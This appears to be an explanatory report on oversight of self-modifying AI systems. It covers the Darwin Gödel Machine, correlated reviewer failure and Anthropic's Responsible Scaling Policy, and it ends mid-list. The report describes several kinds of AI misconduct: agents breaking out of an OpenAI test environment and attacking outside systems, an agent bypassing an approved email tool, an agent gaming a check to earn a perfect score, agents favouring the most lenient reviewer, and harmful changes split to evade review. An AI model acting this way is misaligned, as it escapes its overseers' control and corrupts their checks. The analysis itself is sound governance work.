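# Multi-party oversight of self-modifying AI systems and who sets the rules that bind them

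## What a self-modifying AI system is and who can oversee it

A self-modifying AI system is one that changes its own code or whose models help train their successors. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change or stop it. In single-operator oversight, the operator also writes the safety rules, checks compliance and decides what happens after a breach. In multi-party oversight, at least one of these powers belongs to a body the operator does not control, such as a regulator, an outside assessor or another state.

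People wrote about machines that improve themselves before any existed. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring about an "intelligence explosion". He is quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of such passages, includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, in a process that may continue until it produces superintelligence. Bostrom called this recursive self-improvement, usually shortened to RSI.

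According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job without people. Depending on the definition, a rule about RSI could therefore cover nearly everything a modern AI laboratory does or no existing system at all.

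### Three levels of self-modification

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI). They report that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Disclosed systems therefore partly automate AI research but fall short of full RSI. A simpler kind of self-modification than either involves no training of new models.

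**An agent can edit its own code while its model stays fixed.** An agent is a language model together with the software around it, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, is a coding agent that rewrites this surrounding software. Commercial agents can do something similar on a smaller scale. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes agents that write new functions or alter their own prompts while they run. In its example, an agent writes a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool the company controls. The agent then has a capability that nobody approved, even though its model has not been retrained. Kaptein and colleagues call this an emerging concern, since most agents now used in business cannot run code without constraints.

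**Models do part of the research behind their successors.** Anthropic, for example, states in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

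OpenAI gives a comparable account of itself in *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, which would cross the line that Sarma and colleagues draw.

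**In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement.** There is no real example yet. A hypothetical one is a future Claude that chooses the experiments, trains the next Claude and hands the work over to it. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

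People who agree on these facts still disagree about how far partial automation is from full RSI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. In strong recursion, it plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion is the historical norm; iron tools, for example, helped make more iron. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, even after the evaluation nonprofit METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic, because human researchers probably still specify the tasks. An OpenAI employee has an interest in this reading, since it counts against banning the practice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit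 that campaigns on AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times that he sees research coming "closer and closer to fully autonomous" in Anthropic's figures.

One independent test favours the more cautious view of current abilities. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days each and a computing budget. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral because they were judging rival answers to their own questions. But the agents failed at matters of judgement, such as recognising a dead end, and Anthropic and OpenAI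 also say that judgement is what humans still contribute.

Outsiders lack the data to settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting by AI laboratories or leading hardware vendors on how much research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their figures voluntarily, and each company chose its own measure.

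### Why self-modification strains oversight

An approval covers the version that the reviewer examined. Once the system changes, that version soon stops running, and the approval doesn't cover its replacement. The same happens more slowly when a company replaces one model with the next. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, first as it stood on April 27 and then with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report and the review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview, a stronger model, while METR was conducting its review. They had been using it since March at the latest, when Anthropic polled 130 of them about how much it raised their output.

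The system may also help to write or run its own tests. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and a Claude judge decides whether a coding session counts as a success. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, bugs that skilled engineers had missed. Because engineers wrote that code, the result shows that Claude catches some human mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the code.

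The quantity of changes also makes human review harder. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but reviewers still have to read them. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a person who faces a mass of context under time pressure may only rubber-stamp a request, and that the steps leading up to the request may already contain the violation.

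More time would not fully solve this. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that real-time oversight of code changes made by language models is not meaningful in complex systems, because even the people developing the software often do not understand what a change will do. Tests and formal proofs can help, but someone must first know what to test for.

A commentary in the National Law Review, a legal publication, proposes that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. It also notes that most current frameworks assume a human who can observe, evaluate and intervene. A signed form is evidence of approval, but the firm would also have to establish that the approver understood the change and that the system waited for the answer.

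### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control by timing and function, though discussions of AI safety often use the two terms interchangeably. Control is operational, and it acts before or while the system runs to prevent a failure. Examples include a shutdown procedure and a sandbox that keeps an agent off the internet. Oversight is either a governance function or a review after the event, such as an audit of last month's code changes, and it works through detection, repair and incentives.

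Oversight and control depend on each other. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before release, counts as oversight in this scheme, but it prevents harm only if someone then uses a control to fix or block what the testers found. According to Manheim and Homewood, all preventive oversight needs control. An outside assessor with full access but no power to halt anything can inform the public and embarrass the operator, but can do no more unless someone with that power acts.

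The paper suggests multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure where no better one exists. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assessor sees half of all changes and spots 80% of the harmful ones among them, and that the operator repairs half of what the assessor reports. The arrangement then corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of harmful changes. Better detection alone could raise this to 25% at most. Coverage depends largely on what the operator lets the assessor see, and remediation on what the operator does with the findings.

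Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood use the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or as a built-in control in a system that includes both. The same choice applies to an automated code reviewer. If the reviewer is part of the system that writes the code, an assessor must examine it too and cannot count it as an independent check.

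### Four questions for any arrangement

Four questions bring out who holds which power over a self-modifying system:

- Who writes the rule?
- Who checks whether the system and its operator follow it?
- Who can stop the system?
- Who can change the rule?

Checking counts mostly as oversight and stopping as control. Who writes the rule and who can change it are separate questions, because a company may adopt a rule that outsiders drafted but keep the right to amend it. The rule then binds the company only as long as the company agrees with it.

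In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment broke out and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had committed to slowing or stopping work that it could not sufficiently safeguard. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments. OpenAI wrote the commitment, judged whether the conditions for a pause were met, carried out the pause and could revise the commitment. This is single-operator oversight, even though it led to a real pause, because the operator is the answer to all four questions.

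An outside party also played a part in the episode, though no rule had provided for it. According to the National Law Review, the developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack. A victim that raises the alarm supplies information but holds none of the four powers. The arrangement would have been multi-party if an independent body had been entitled to inspect the test environment or to decide when training could resume.

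Two approvers inside one company are not separate parties, because both answer to the same management, which can overrule them, reassign them or change the procedure. This is true even if a safety team and a product team disagree strongly, although the second signature may catch real mistakes. A body that holds oversight power is a separate party only if the operator does not control it. This criterion doesn't measure competence, so a second party can be as mistaken as the first.

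### What additional reviewers add

A simple calculation shows when more reviewers help. Each reviewer is assumed to wrongly approve 10% of harmful changes and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones. These rates are not measurements and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a single reviewer lets through 10% of harmful changes. If three reviewers err independently and two must approve, the share that gets through is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three must approve, it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if the reviewers have the same blind spots, any harmful change that one misses, they all miss, and the share stays at 10% under either voting rule. This is called correlated failure, in which several checkers miss the same fault because they share evidence, methods or interests.

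Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, so the table includes a middle case. In it, 5% of harmful changes fool every reviewer, and the reviewers make their other errors independently. Each reviewer still errs 10% of the time overall.

| Approval needed from | Harmful changes let through, independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared | Harmless changes blocked, independent errors |
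|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% | 27.1% |

In the middle case, unanimous approval lets through 5.0% of harmful changes, fifty times the rate for independent errors. A fourth or fifth reviewer with the same blind spot would barely lower this rate. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure, and that further review helps only with fallibility. A harmful change split into a series of small edits, each of which looks harmless on its own, could get past any number of reviewers who look at one edit at a time.

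The unanimity rule also blocks 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of harmless changes if reviewers' refusals are independent. An operator whose system proposes changes all day therefore has a strong reason to want a laxer rule or more lenient reviewers. Two-of-three approval blocks only 2.8%, which makes it the better compromise if the reviewers' errors are independent and a harmful change is reversible. If one harmful change could do permanent damage, the extra refusals under unanimity may be worth accepting.

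The table's second row covers the case where the party under review can choose which verdict to rely on. When approval from any one of three reviewers is enough, 27.1% of harmful changes get through, more than with a single reviewer. Agents did something similar in the research test that R&D World describes. They sent their drafts to several automated review tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. An operator that picks its own assessor from several candidates could also choose the most lenient. Outside reviewers who all work from documents the operator selected have a different problem, because none of them sees what the operator left out.

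## A coding agent that rewrites itself: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from an older, theoretical design. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change helps. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how a formal system can contain statements about itself, and Schmidhuber's program similarly reasons about its own code.

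The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever is known about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to outcomes. A typical one is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the machine's life, *T*:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

A component called the proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches. If the code is left as it is, the search continues, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. The new program may replace the proof searcher too.

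This rule is very strict, but the proof holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function, which people must supply. If the utility function rewards speed and omits safety, the machine could prove that an unsafe change is useful. Schmidhuber also points out that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove with the axioms, time and memory it has. For real AI systems, that would rule out most improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) gives the example of an extra testing tool, which may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced proof with tests.

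### How the loop works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a frozen language model, meaning one that nobody retrains during the experiment, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. **Archive.** The system keeps an archive of working agents and their scores. At the start, it holds only the original agent.
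2. **Choice of a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
3. **Change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of a failed task and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Benchmark run.** The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and automated tests score its answers.
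5. **Storage.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system picks a parent at random, weighting each agent by *s* × *h*, where *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) and *h* = 1/(1 + number of working offspring). The value of *s* rises steeply around a score of 50%. In a hypothetical archive of three agents, one scores 50% and has no offspring, another scores 50% and has four, and the third scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.047, so the system picks them about 77%, 15% and 7% of the time.

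A new agent does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive, so even the weakest agent can still be chosen as a parent. In the lineage that led to the main experiment's best agent, two agents scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

### What the experiment found

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent must resolve reported problems in existing Python projects, often by editing several files. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a solution in a single file.

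Testing happened in stages to save money. Every agent first attempted 10 tasks, and only those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents then attempted more, for a total of 200 tasks each. Even so, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The scores below come from subsets of each benchmark.

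| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Three runs on the Polyglot subset averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there was consistent across runs.

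The table also shows how much of the gain came from self-improvement in the strict sense. When the original agent made every change, SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, but the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version that relied on the original agent.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained a tool for replacing an exact piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. One agent added a check that rejected any of its own answers that edited only test files. The best agent roughly matched OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

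Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 33.3%, against 32.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the 1.3-point gain on Polyglot is weak support.

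SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI, which had introduced the filtered set in August 2024, published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

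These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they do not cancel the rise from 20% to 50%, because the starting and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same kind of tests. The faults matter more for the loop, since a faulty test can lower a good agent's ranking and leave it with fewer descendants.

### What later systems can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that told it what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is one editable program that both solves tasks and rewrites agents, so it can also change how it makes later changes.

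| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Hyperagents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Chosen by the researchers | Chosen by the researchers |
| Language model | Frozen | Frozen |

Hyperagents did no better at coding, reaching 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, but they did better in other fields. The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then took only the part that rewrites agents and had it improve a new agent for grading olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds, the median score rose from 0 to 62%, compared with a median of 0 for the original rewriting part.

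This suggests that the system had learned something general about improving agents. But the new agent started with a score of 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The head start had also faded after 200 rounds, when hyperagents with earlier experience scored 64% and those without it scored 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

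In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change how it was scored, partly for safety and partly to stop it from gaming the evaluation. They describe letting it change the scoring and the choice of parents as future work, and have tried the latter in a preliminary experiment.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers other self-modifying agents, including Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle that changes both the model and the software around it, but limits each change so that people can inspect it.

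*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, reports that some research agents now revise the scoring guides and verifiers that judge their own output. This is the most important extension for oversight. It may produce better checks, but it also gives the system under review part of the power to change the rules it is judged by.

### Safeguards and who held each power

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict limits on time and computing resources. The agents had limited network access and could not alter the host machine. The archive preserved each code change and its test results, so the researchers could trace an agent's ancestry or return to an earlier version. They monitored scores and code changes and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. They did not use any of the agents on real software projects.

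The loop tested and stored new agents without human intervention, and no one approved individual changes. The researchers reviewed its work while it ran or afterwards. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the isolation and time limits were control, while the monitoring and the archive served oversight.

All four powers belonged to the research team:

- **Writing the rule.** The researchers chose the benchmarks and the tasks, and set the conditions for entering the archive. Outsiders had written the tasks, but had no say in how the team used them.
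- **Checking.** Automated tests scored the agents, and the researchers inspected logs and code.
- **Stopping the system.** The researchers controlled the environment and could end a run.
- **Changing the rule.** The researchers could alter the tests, the selection formula or the scope of permitted edits.

This was single-operator oversight, which is normal for a laboratory experiment. The team released its code, which lets outsiders examine the method but gives them no power over a run.

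Even this careful setup had weak points. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, although the agents solving the tasks could not. The researchers looked for answers copied into the code and found none. *ModularRSI* (2026) later treats this kind of exposure as a design question and compares self-improving systems by whether they keep benchmark data out of the improvement process. *Darwin Gödel Machine* is also unclear in one place about whether the system may change how it is tested, because its ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement.

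### Whoever writes the test writes the rule

In a side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score on a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. The loop had no other measure of success, so its selection process ranked this agent best.

The same thing can happen without any trick. Suppose a delivery company has an agent that rewrites its own route-planning code, and the company scores each new version by kilometres driven per parcel. Company policy also requires rest breaks for drivers, but the score does not measure them, so a version that cuts the breaks will rank above one that keeps them. The manager who chose the score has set the rule that shapes the agent, and the policy on breaks has no influence on which version wins.

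Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They suggest that developers could add safety to the criteria, or build in a part that can halt the rest of the system and that the system cannot modify. Either measure would help only if someone can express the missing property as a test. It is much easier to test whether drivers get a rest break than whether they are treated fairly.

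An outside body that drafts a policy for a self-rewriting agent therefore has little influence if the operator writes the test. To share the power to write the rule, that body would need a say in what the test measures, how much each part counts and when the test changes. A test written by outsiders can still have faults. The research team did not write SWE-bench, but the benchmark's faults still affected which agents were selected. An outside test-writer would need a way to receive error reports and make corrections, as well as some tasks that neither the agent nor its operator has seen.

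### When an ordinary firm runs such an agent

A research team can keep its agents in an isolated environment indefinitely, but a firm wants to put them to work. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, published in March 2026, considers what the directors of such a firm owe their company. Its argument covers AI systems that make lasting changes to the mechanism that improves them, become better at making such changes, and are subject to only limited human control over the process, whatever the company calls them. A logistics firm's routing agent may qualify if it rewrites its scheduling code overnight.

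The author's central claim is that design choices make such systems ungovernable. A company may switch off tamper-proof logs to improve performance, leave out human approval for self-modification, or let a model deploy its own code. These choices can make economic sense because monitoring is expensive and qualified staff are hard to find. The author therefore considers the resulting lack of oversight deliberate.

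The legal basis is the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 decision in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about serious risks reaches the board. They can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended a duty of oversight to corporate officers within their own areas. At the logistics firm, those officers could include the chief technology officer who designed the agent.

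Stanford Law School recommends human approval for sensitive actions, isolation, and tamper-proof logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment had isolation and a detailed record of changes, but did not require human approval for each change. A firm could reasonably require approval only when a new version leaves the test environment. The agent might then produce 80 versions overnight, and a person would review only the one the firm wants to use. The reviewer would still need to read every change that version inherited from its ancestors and have the authority to reject the version.

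The threat of liability is weaker than the list of controls may suggest. Shareholders who sue must set out specific facts that show bad faith, not just negligence. Courts generally let directors choose among reasonable reporting systems, so lacking one particular control does not prove a breach. Even a deliberate decision to save money on monitoring may count as ordinary business judgement. No court has yet applied the duty to a self-modifying AI system.

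The clearest case for liability would be a board that was specifically warned that a design would make the agent impossible to monitor, and went ahead without adequate controls. This gives boards an incentive to avoid being warned, because a warning in the minutes makes them easier to sue. The duty to have a reporting system reduces that incentive but does not remove it. A board that receives a brief, reassuring report every quarter may be fairly safe from liability even if the agent's test is badly designed.

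### What the duty does for outsiders

A Caremark claim belongs to the company. Shareholders usually bring it on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A driver whom the routing agent deprives of rest, or a customer whose deliveries fail, cannot use the claim to get compensation. They would have to rely on other law, such as employment law, contract or negligence.

The interests of shareholders and outsiders can also diverge. Suppose the agent saves the firm $2 million a year but causes other people $3 million in losses, for which the firm pays them $500,000. Society is $1 million worse off, but the firm is $1.5 million better off, so its shareholders have little reason to complain. That changes if directors knowingly let the agent's schedules break a law on driving hours, because they then risk a finding of bad faith.

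Two cases that Stanford Law School discusses show how directors' liability for poor oversight can depend on other laws. In 2020, attackers used SolarWinds' software updates to break into the networks of thousands of its customers. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, but the court dismissed the claims despite the widespread harm to outsiders, because the complaint did not show bad faith. At AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, the board had ignored years of warnings about an illegal repackaging programme for cancer drugs. The company paid $885 million in criminal and civil penalties, and the court found a substantial likelihood that the directors were liable. In that case, existing law already protected the public, so the company lost money through penalties for the harm to outsiders.

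The Caremark duty can therefore give directors a reason to take other laws seriously, but it cannot replace those laws. It also operates mainly after harm has occurred. The operator does not control the court, but the court judges the directors' conduct and does not inspect each new version of the agent. Before any harm occurs, the firm still writes the test, checks the results and decides whether the agent keeps running.

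## A company that writes its own limits: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tries to set limits before harm occurs by writing rules for itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. No company had published a policy of this kind before, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them that year.

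### From a pledge to public goals

In early versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. It set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Under a 2025 edition, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was still far from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed no further safeguards.

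Anthropic added the limit on automated research in October 2024, a year after the policy's first version. It set a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, since such systems could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded its original threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help, to a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for them.

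In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. The lower, AI R&D-4, was "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". The higher was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them.

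On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included the pledge.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two new kinds of document took the place of the pledge:

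- **Frontier Safety Roadmaps** list goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend). Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly.
- **Risk Reports** come out every three to six months. In them Anthropic describes its models' abilities and its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

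By April Anthropic had met two roadmap goals by launching a set of unconventional security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were to start projects and write a report, so meeting them is weak evidence that the models became safer.

The old pledge also had an exception. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, quotes a clause that applied if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" in response, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz considers the new position a different kind of commitment because Anthropic no longer needs a rival to act first.

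The February revision shows that Anthropic could withdraw its central safety pledge by following its own procedure, without the consent of any regulator, customer or rival. Anthropic may have acted because a threshold was close. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the company's own account, that the danger depends on all developers, not just Anthropic. No one knows whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge when it mattered. Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed a research threshold, so the pledge had not yet required it to stop a training run on that ground.

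### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers without costing more than about five times as much. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
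- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

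In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of models grows 9 times (3 × 3). Over two such years it grows 81 times (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means fitting growth of roughly 81 times into one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

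Version 3.0 was less precise. It referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubled productivity. Anthropic corrected the wording in April.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Other sources of progress then weaken, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI research tools, which keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case does not count, because the slowdown from other causes could continue to offset the help from AI.

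That decision made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still declared four months later that it had been reached, which counts against the suspicion that the company would keep redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. But the declaration had smaller consequences for the company than under the old policy, because it no longer committed Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

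### Who decides

Most decisions under the policy start with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but has no financial stake in the company, also has a role.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and whether development or deployment goes ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
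| The same, if the case depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and the Trust |
| What an unclear passage in the policy means | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether to change the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, the board approves after consulting the Trust |
| Who reviews a Risk Report from outside | Anthropic selects after consulting the board, the Trust approves |
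| Whether to hold an extra outside review | The Trust can require one |

The Trust gained its powers over outside review only in April 2026, and they make it harder for Anthropic to choose a lenient assessor. Anthropic also bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing it. About once a year it commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not on whether its decisions were sound.

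Some checks come from inside the company. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. At least one board member must receive any breach report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees may well notice things an outsider would miss, but they cannot halt a training run.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 added a layer of founder control. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a structure in which chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share. The Trust elects a majority of the board. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is also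 a co-founder. Both people who propose changes to the policy therefore belong to the group that holds the controlling share.

Mowshowitz, who read the original share-offering document in detail, describes the other share classes. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes. The Trust elects its directors through Class T shares, which have no economic value and no vote on most other issues. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters, and an employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' share will eventually lapse, and he expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

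The Trust is the closest this arrangement has to a second party. It can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, and the directors it elects can vote down a change to the policy. But the Trust itself only has a right to be consulted on such changes. If Mowshowitz is right about the share classes, insiders also have the final say in a serious conflict. Anthropic remains close to single-operator oversight, with an important exception for decisions based on comparisons with competitors.

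### The threshold in the share prospectus

A company that offers shares to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Anthropic had to tell investors about risks to its business, and its own safety threshold was one of them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with an AI system as co-author, compares three versions of the passage:

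- **October 26.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
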